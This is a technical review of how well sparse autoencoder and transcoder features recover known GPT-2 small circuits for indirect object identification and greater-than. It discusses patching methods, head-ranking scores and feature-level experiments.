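# Testing sparse dictionary circuits against known circuits in language models

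## The two mapped circuits and the dictionaries tested against them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Its main unit of explanation is the circuit, the set of components and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. Two of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2 small, a language model of roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped how the model picks the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) mapped how it completes a span of years with a later year. Both teams worked by hand, changing one internal component after another and recording the effect on the output.

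Since 2023, another line of work has developed around sparse autoencoders and related methods. These learn, without labels, to describe a network's internal activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many researchers hope that features will make better parts for a circuit than the architecture's own components. Nobody knows what the true features of a language model are, so a learned dictionary can't be checked against them directly. The closest substitute is a circuit that people have already mapped by other means, and researchers have used the two GPT-2 circuits this way for several years. They still do, although GPT-2 small is now a very small and very old model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's errors on the name task, uses that task partly because its findings can be compared with earlier work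 on the circuit.

### What happens to a prompt inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (the embedding) and passes the vectors through 12 layers. The running vector at a token position is that position's residual stream. Components read from the stream and add their output back to it; they never overwrite it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of a layer in essentially this form:

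$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Because each component adds its output to the same vector, researchers can measure how much any component contributed to the final vector. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

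The sum in the first equation runs over the layer's 12 attention heads (the whole model has 144). A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one, and the match between query and key determines how much attention each position receives. The head then writes a mix of the values at those positions, weighted by attention. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through its query, its keys, or its values. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

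The MLP layer in the second equation processes each token position separately, through 3,072 neurons. It can transform the information already at a position, but only attention heads can move information from one token to another.

### Patching, ablation and logit difference

Researchers intervene on a model's components to find out which ones matter for a behaviour. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Researchers then use the change in the model's output as evidence of whether the component matters.

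Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset, so they used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged prompts (for instance, that a head outputs a name) and removes whatever varies (which name). Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to do the task. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

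*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. "Noising" copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, which shows whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. "Denoising" copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising just one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who runs only that test will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Path patching is a finer version in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen destination, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

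The usual score for the name task is the logit difference:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

Here IO is the correct name and S the repeated one. A difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and at that value the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model put IO above S in 99.3% of prompts, though the average probability of IO was only 49% because many other words could follow. The 2026 audit reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires the correct name to be more probable than every other token, not just the other name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference over other scores, in part because it can reveal components that push against the right answer,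 such as the two in the name circuit.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Here "Mary" is the IO, the two occurrences of "John" are S1 and S2, and the last token, "to", is END, the position from which the model predicts the next word. A model can solve every prompt of this kind by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards.

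First, at the token after S1, here "went", previous-token heads attend one position back and copy in the information that "John" came before it. Then, at S2, two groups of heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction heads attend to "went", because the previous-token heads have marked it as following a "John". Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after A B ... A. In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not investigate in detail how that works.

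All of this information is now at S2, but the model makes its prediction at END. S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2 (with an average attention of 0.51), copy what the earlier heads wrote, and feed it into the queries of the last group, the name mover heads. Those heads attend from END back to the names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition signal turns their attention away from S1, so they attend to "Mary", the IO token, with an average attention of 0.59. To check that name movers copy, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token and computed what a name mover would write if it attended only to that token. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

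What exactly do the S-inhibition heads pass on? Wang and colleagues separated two signals by patching in outputs from altered prompts. A token signal carries the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John"), and a position signal carries the location of S1 ("avoid that place, whoever stands there"). Inverting the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model now preferred the wrong name. Inverting the token signal alone only lowered it to 1.77. With each signal coded as +1 for original and −1 for inverted, a sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

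$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

The position signal originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its content stayed open. A longer prefix before the sentence left the logit difference unchanged, which rules out absolute position, and the authors guessed at the distance between S1 and S2, but they wrote that they had no complete answer. (Sparse autoencoder features later suggested a different one.)

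Two further classes of heads complicate the circuit. Negative name mover heads attend to the IO as name movers do, but lower its logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found that it behaves the same way throughout. When earlier layers already predict a token that occurs in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. Backup name mover heads contribute little until the regular ones are removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

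| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | marks the token that follows S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signals the repetition and the place of S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turns name movers away from S1 |
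| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raises the IO logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lowers the IO logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies | copies names once the name movers are gone |

That makes 26 heads, the number given in the full paper's abstract and in its head-by-head list. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site gives 28, as does the workshop abstract on the NeurIPS site. Neither of those abstracts lists its heads, so 26 is the count to use.

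Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, and measured faithfulness as the gap in average logit difference between the circuit and the whole model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit failed their hardest test of completeness, and later work has raised further questions about it. It also contains only attention heads, which matters particularly for what follows. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact when they tested the circuit, but when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. So the MLP layers play some role in this task that the circuit doesn't describe.

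### The greater-than circuit

The second reference circuit has MLP layers at its centre. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits "1732" into the tokens "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The prompts used 120 nouns (wars, dynasties, pilgrimages), seven centuries, and start years YY from 02 to 98. With $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit year $y$, the score is the probability difference:

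$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so Hanna and colleagues also checked that probability rises sharply at the start year by comparing the probabilities of the years just above and below it.

For patching, they replaced the start year with 01. A component that normally raises years above 32 raises years above 01 on the altered prompt, so patching in its output worsens the score. Working back from the logits as Wang and colleagues had, they found two stages. In the first, heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend from the last position to the start year and copy it over. (Two figure captions print 7.11 and 8.10, which look like slips.) Translated directly into logits, the output of these heads spikes at the start year itself.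 That would be a wrong final answer, since 32 is not greater than 32, but the second stage uses it as input.

MLP layers 8 to 11 make up that second stage. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next fifty years, which fits the fact that wars and dynasties seldom last longer. MLP 10 stands out for its direct effect on the output. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 56%, while patching its paths through MLP 11 reduced it by 16%. For MLP 9, the corresponding reductions were 28% and 32%.

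Hanna and colleagues then patched the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern over the vocabulary up or down, while the correct cutoff has to move with the start year. Together, though, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top one or two hundred produce a sharper one. It is less clear how the layer arrives at the right activations. The start years lie in order along a curve in the layer's input, which could explain them, but removing the dimensions that carry this ordering hardly changed the model's performance.

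To check their circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the altered 01 prompts to everything except the circuit's paths. The model kept a probability difference of 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they fed the altered prompts only to the circuit, the difference was −36.6%. The 89.5% here and the 87% for IOI come from different interventions and different scores, so they can't be used to rank the circuits.

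### From heads and neurons to features

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 appear in both circuits. The overlap is not entirely a coincidence, because in "1732 to the year 17" the token "32" follows an earlier "17", which is the pattern an induction head continues. But each head points to a person in one prompt and supplies a year in the other, so calling it part of "the IOI circuit" doesn't describe most of what it does.

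In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features all seemed related. This method is rough because it judges relatedness by eye from ten features, and it depends on the same features whose value is in question. For one head, though, they confirmed the result without features. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, also copies digits and completes web addresses, and ablating it hurt both of those tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Head 10.7, by contrast, does a single general job. Its role in IOI looked peculiar until the work on copy suppression showed it to be one instance of that job.

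Neurons have the same problem, and it is usually worse. Many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. In this account, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and a network can use these if it tolerates some interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two sparse features are seldom active together.

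Elhage and colleagues' simplest case has five features and two dimensions. When the features are active often, the network represents the two most important ones and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The represented features then outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot line up with them one to one. If language models do the same thing, their meaningful directions do not correspond to neurons, and neurons are the wrong units for describing the model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

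### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Superposition suggests a remedy. If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can train a second network to find the set. This is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the SAE takes an activation $x$, computes feature strengths $c$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

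$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is a direction $f_i$ in the dictionary, and a feature is one such direction together with its strength on a given token. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

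where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises total feature strength and so keeps most features at zero, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them. The reconstruction is never perfect. On the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues typically used 20 features or fewer per token, and in most layers splicing in the reconstruction recovered between 75% and 90% of the predictive performance that deleting the activation would cost. Whatever the dictionary misses stays behind as an error term, and a feature circuit has to account for it somehow.

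An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point. It does not describe how an MLP layer produced it, and to connect a feature before the layer with a feature after it one would have to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces that step. It is a sparse network that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

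$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The formulas are almost those of the SAE. The difference is in the target, which is now the layer's output instead of the transcoder's own input. The gain lies in attribution, the estimate of how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one. For feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token, Dunefsky and colleagues derive a direct contribution of

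$$z_i \,\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The first factor depends on the prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so it describes a connection that holds for all prompts.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this so that a feature can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as its own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it for layers $\ell = 1, \dots, L$, with $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream and $y^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output:

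$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The tanh levels off, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their strengths. Cross-layer features are appealing because they could shorten circuits. A single one might represent several consecutive MLP layers that push in the same direction, as MLPs 9 to 11 do in the greater-than circuit.

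Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and call the result a replacement model. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in and freeze the attention patterns, which makes the outputs match exactly. They warn that matching outputs do not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

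Newer work has changed the tools more than the idea. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the K strongest features per token across all layers combined. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave better reconstructions and more complete circuits than choosing features layer by layer.

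*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. One of its tests measures how closely a transcoder's response to small changes in its input matches that of the real MLP layer. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, transcoders did somewhat worse than a sparse selection of ordinary neurons, and the neuron-like features explained nearly all of the match the transcoders did achieve. This is one measure on one family of models, but if the result holds up, then even if neurons are the wrong units, the evidence that transcoder features are the right ones is weaker than it seemed in 2024.

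### What agreement with a reference circuit can mean

A dictionary describes a model in terms of features, while the reference circuits describe it in terms of attention heads and MLP layers, so researchers must specify in what respect the two should agree before they can test whether they do.

The loosest standard is that the dictionary and the known circuit involve the same heads. A researcher trains a dictionary on attention outputs, finds which heads the task-relevant features come from, and compares them with the circuit's 26 heads. This is easy to score, but it doesn't test what the heads do. The list of 26 is also partly arbitrary, because Wang and colleagues chose to include eight backup heads with an effect above 2%. A dictionary that omits one of these, such as head 11.9, has made only a minor error.

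Researchers can also check whether a dictionary represents the same intermediate information as the circuit. The IOI circuit implies that something at S2 represents that S1 was repeated and where S1 is, and the greater-than circuit implies that something at the last position represents the start year. By this stricter standard, a good dictionary should have features for this information that are active at those positions. If the circuit map doesn't specify something, such as the content of the position signal, a feature can supply it, but the researcher then needs a separate experiment because the map can't be used to check that feature.

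A third standard is causal effect. If features carry the position signal, editing them should lower the logit difference from 3.55 to near −1, as inverting the signal did. The earliest use of the IOI task on an SAE was a loose test of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues patched features in the residual stream to change the model's answer from one name to another, and needed fewer features than principal components, a standard non-sparse decomposition. Their model was Pythia-410M, and the GPT-2 map does not cover that model's individual heads. A dictionary can therefore do well on causal effect without having been compared to a known circuit.

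The strictest standard is that the connections match, so that feature A feeds feature B where the reference circuit has head A feeding head B. The methods make this hard to test. The connection that makes GPT-2 small choose "Mary" runs from the S-inhibition heads into the queries of the name movers, changing where the name movers attend. Attribution with frozen attention patterns cannot show this influence, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge for their own graphs. A second problem is that Wang and colleagues' path patching counts a route from one head to another through an MLP layer as direct, whereas a transcoder graph places features along that route and turns one edge into two or more. The greater-than circuit is a fairer test of edges because Hanna and colleagues treated MLP layers as nodes and traced the connections between them.

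## Comparing lists of attention heads

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) developed a procedure for comparing heads that takes seconds. They tested it on IOI, greater-than, and docstring completion, in which a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

### Ranking heads by their codes

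The procedure needs positive and negative prompts for each task, and O'Neill and Bui compiled 250 of each. A positive prompt for IOI is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", where the answer is "Sam". The matching negative prompt replaces the second "Elon" with a third name, "Andrej", so neither earlier name is the obvious answer. For greater-than, the negative prompts put the end year in an earlier century than the start year ("The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19"), and for docstrings they use random argument names.

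O'Neill and Bui run the prompts through the model, record what every head writes, and average each head's output over the token positions. In GPT-2 small, this yields 144 vectors of 768 numbers per prompt. They train a single SAE on the vectors from only ten prompts. It is a task SAE, trained only on prompts of the task, whereas a full-distribution SAE is trained on general text. It is also unusually small, with 200 features for 768 dimensions, so it has to compress. They expected compression to favour whatever separates positive from negative prompts.

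Next they discard the feature strengths and keep only the number of the strongest feature, which gives each head one integer code per prompt:

$$c_h = \arg\max_j \, z_{h,j}$$

If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ produces on positive prompts and $N_h$ the set it produces on negative ones, the head's score is

$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|}$$

If a head has codes 4, 17 and 52 on positive prompts and codes 17 and 80 on negative prompts, two of its four distinct codes (4 and 52) occur only on positive prompts, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of distinct codes is optional and changes little. A softmax then rescales the scores so that they sum to one, and the circuit includes every head whose rescaled score is above a threshold $\theta$.

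O'Neill and Bui also have an edge-level version. For each pair of heads, it counts the pairs of codes that the heads produce together on positive prompts but never on negative ones. It then keeps the top-ranked pairs of heads and scores each head by how often it appears among them. The result is still a list of heads, and it doesn't test the connections in a circuit, because two heads can produce codes together without either one feeding the other.

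The ranking doesn't use patching or ablation, so the whole process, including training, takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, while the standard automated method takes hours. But without these interventions, a high score shows only a correlation. A head could respond to the repeated name and have no effect on the answer.

### How well the lists match

The length of the list depends on the threshold, so O'Neill and Bui report ROC AUC, which covers all thresholds at once. This is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the reference circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compare their method with three others. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a set amount. HISP ranks heads by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. Subnetwork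 probing learns a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving performance. The table gives head-level scores, with one fixed setting for the SAE and the better of two ablation types for each of the other methods.

| Task | SAE codes | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
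| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 |

The SAE method has a clear lead over the older methods on IOI. On greater-than, its lead is 0.02, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.058 between training runs, and on docstrings two of the older methods do better. When O'Neill and Bui tuned the SAE separately for each task, the docstring score rose to 0.945, but they tuned it against the known circuit, which a researcher looking for a new circuit wouldn't have.

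O'Neill and Bui claim better precision (the share of listed heads that belong to the circuit) and better recall (the share of the circuit's heads that are listed), but they give no figures for either. For IOI, they list 40 heads and the reference has 26, so precision can't exceed 65%. For greater-than, they list 29 heads and count nine in the reference, so precision can't exceed 31%. Many of the extra greater-than heads are in layers 10 and 11, where Hanna and colleagues attributed the work to MLP layers. O'Neill and Bui suggest that a method that analyzes only heads may attribute to them what the MLPs do.

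The IOI list includes both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which ACDC finds only at a threshold so low that it also includes many irrelevant heads. The list includes one of the two previous-token heads, 2.2, but misses the other, 4.11. Such a miss is expected because a previous-token head does much the same thing whether or not a name is repeated, and the score depends only on differences. O'Neill and Bui noticed this problem and added random text to the SAE's training data, but the IOI ranking got worse.

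On the docstring task, the dictionary's list leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which are part of the circuit as originally described. The ACDC paper had already concluded that these two heads do nothing relevant on docstring prompts. The reference circuit is therefore probably wrong to include them, but ROC AUC still penalizes the dictionary for leaving them out.

O'Neill and Bui also tested whether the attention heads on their list could do the task alone. They kept those heads intact and replaced every other head's activation with its activation from a prompt with the subject's name swapped, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

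| Heads left intact | Number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 144 | 3.55 |
| Reference circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit found from SAE codes | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random complements (average of 100) | 40 | −1.97 |
| None (corrupted model) | 0 | −3.55 |

(The figure for random complements comes from the paper's text. Its tables print −2.23, which fits the normalised score of 0.19 printed beside it.)

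O'Neill and Bui treat a higher logit difference as better, so they rank their circuit slightly below the reference. If faithfulness instead means closeness to the full model, as it did for Wang and colleagues, the found circuit ranks higher, because its logit difference is 0.07 from the full model's and the reference's is 0.56 away. Neither ranking is strong evidence about the dictionary, because the found circuit has 14 more heads than the reference and O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold that gave the best agreement with the reference list. Random complements are also an easy baseline to beat, because a set of heads drawn from outside the found circuit will lack most of the heads that matter.

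O'Neill and Bui ran one comparison without the dictionary. They averaged each head's output over positive and over negative prompts, and scored the head by the size of the difference. With ten prompts, this ranked heads less well than the SAE codes did. With about 500, it reached roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the codes' results. The SAE adds little on greater-than, because the codes also need all 500 prompts there, at the counting stage. It is more useful on IOI, where it needs only ten prompts, and on docstrings, where it still works well but the plain difference got worse with more data.

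Other methods match its speed without using a dictionary. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) recovers the manual circuits quickly and with high ROC AUC, and its method is especially good at finding negative and backup name movers. The older methods are also unreliable baselines. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC returns a different circuit when the heads within a layer are merely renumbered, and edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to ACDC, returns a different circuit when only the names in the IOI prompts change. Because of this instability, a lead of a few hundredths over such methods is weak evidence for anything.

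### Assigning features to heads

Kissane and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started from full-distribution SAEs, one for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, and asked which head each feature belongs to. Their SAEs read the outputs of a layer's 12 heads laid end to end, before the layer mixes them. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so a feature's direction $d_i$ has 768 entries and falls naturally into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

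$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

A feature spread evenly over the layer would give each head about 0.08. The score depends only on the SAE's weights, so it takes very little compute. It is only a proxy, though, because a head with a long slice accounts for much of the feature's direction but may not supply the feature on a particular prompt. Ranking features this way also favours those that rely on one head, so a head-by-head survey will tend to miss features that rely on several. In a two-layer model, for example, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which", and three heads contributed substantially to it.

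In their survey of GPT-2 small, they used this share to pick ten features for each head, then looked for a common theme in the text that activated those features most. The early layers mostly had features for single words and word pairs, the middle layers had more abstract features, and the last layer had mostly grammatical ones. The table lists several notable heads from the IOI circuit, with the survey's description of each and its class in the circuit.

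| Head | Class in the IOI circuit | Theme of its top features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | variants of "of" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | duplicate tokens |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | previous token |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | phrases of reasoning and justification |
| 9.9 | Name mover | copying, usually of names |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | specific concepts, such as actions done to eyes |
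| 10.6 | Backup name mover | official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | completions of capital letters |

The lists match well for heads whose job in IOI is an instance of something they do on all kinds of text, such as induction or copying. They match poorly for S-inhibition heads. Only one of the four is among the survey's notable heads, and its theme has no obvious connection to repeated names. Reducing name movers' attention to a repeated name may be a small part of what these heads do. The poor match may also come from the SAEs, since those for layers 7 and 8 reconstruct activations on IOI prompts poorly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

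In one case the features revealed a difference between two heads that are both labeled induction heads. The top features of head 5.1 were active mainly when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, while those of 5.5 needed only one. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the SAE. On repeated random tokens, 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeated stretch got longer, whereas 5.5's was already 0.7 for short stretches. When they edited real text with long repetitions so that only one token still matched, this average fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for 5.1 but was still 0.43 for 5.5.

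This fits the two reference circuits rather well, although Kissane and colleagues don't make the connection. In the standard IOI prompt only the name recurs, and the IOI circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", three tokens in a row recur ("the year 17"), and the greater-than circuit includes both heads.

### Heads with several roles

The survey's 90% estimate includes every head except the 14 whose features all seemed related. Of the rest, eight had only one or two unrelated features, four had exactly two themes, and 118 had a mixture. But the count depends on how finely one divides themes. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of a text. Kissane and colleagues classed the head as having several roles because the subjects were unrelated, but they acknowledge that one could equally call it a "context" head with a single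 role.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty. Because an SAE feature is one direction and a head can write in many, an SAE splits a single general behaviour such as induction into many features, and someone has to decide that they belong together.

The evidence that some heads have several unrelated jobs is much stronger than the evidence for the 90% figure. Ablation showed this for head 10.2, and Luger and colleagues found a clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a far larger model. Earlier work had identified that head as one that measures line width. On general text, it also links the two halves of years, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Another head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, does something more general, and Luger and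 colleagues' best guess is that it has one role. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall and colleagues studied, is a similar case. Studying a head on one task can therefore reveal only one of its several jobs or make a general job look specialised.

This limits what a matching list can establish. If most of what head 7.9 does involves phrases of justification, a dictionary can assign it many features but none for the repeated name. Even features that respond only to IOI prompts could carry the wrong information. A dictionary that captured the S-inhibition heads' token signal but missed their position signal could still lead a researcher to the same four heads. Detecting such a gap requires looking at individual features, as Kissane and colleagues later did for the position signal.

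O'Neill and Bui's greater-than results show this gap. They trained another SAE with 100 features on prompts about wars and plotted its activations for all heads together. The points separated almost perfectly by century, but within each century the start year appeared only as a noisy gradient. For some individual heads, though, the years fell into rough order. The prompt already ends with the century, so the circuit's heads have to bring forward the year, which this dictionary represents less clearly.

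## Removing single features to find what the position signal says

To find out what information a feature carries, researchers can change that feature alone and measure the effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues did this on IOI prompts in 2023, the first time the task was used to test a sparse autoencoder. A year later, Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time to find out what the position signal contains, which the original study of the circuit had left open.

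### Patching features in order of importance

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token. They trained their dictionaries on about 7 million activations from general text, then tried to make the model treat one prompt as if it were another. A typical base prompt is "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". The target prompt has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob".

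They first ran the model on the target prompt and recorded the strength $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ of every feature $j$ at every token $i$. Then they ran it on the base prompt and edited the residual stream at one layer:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of features to patch. The edit adds only differences in feature strength, so anything the dictionary doesn't capture stays as it was in the base run.

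To choose $F$, they ranked the features with ACDC, the search algorithm that O'Neill and Bui later used as a baseline. In the resulting order, patching the next feature usually brings the model's predictions closer to its predictions for the target prompt, averaged over 50 prompts. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the target probabilities $q$:

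$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Unlike the logit difference, it covers the whole vocabulary, so an edit that produces the right name but disturbs the rest of the distribution scores poorly.

Cunningham and colleagues plotted this divergence against the number of features patched and against the size of the edit. They did the same for principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and for a dictionary trained with the sparsity penalty set to zero. At layer 11, the sparse dictionaries reached a given divergence with fewer features and smaller edits than principal components did. The non-sparse dictionary did not have this advantage, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not from training an autoencoder alone. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less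 accurately, and patching many of their features still didn't bring the divergence as low.

The experiment shows that sparse features isolate the effect of swapping one name for another better than principal components do, but not what those features represent. They might simply be features for particular names, with the edit weakening one for "Bob" and strengthening one for "Vanessa".

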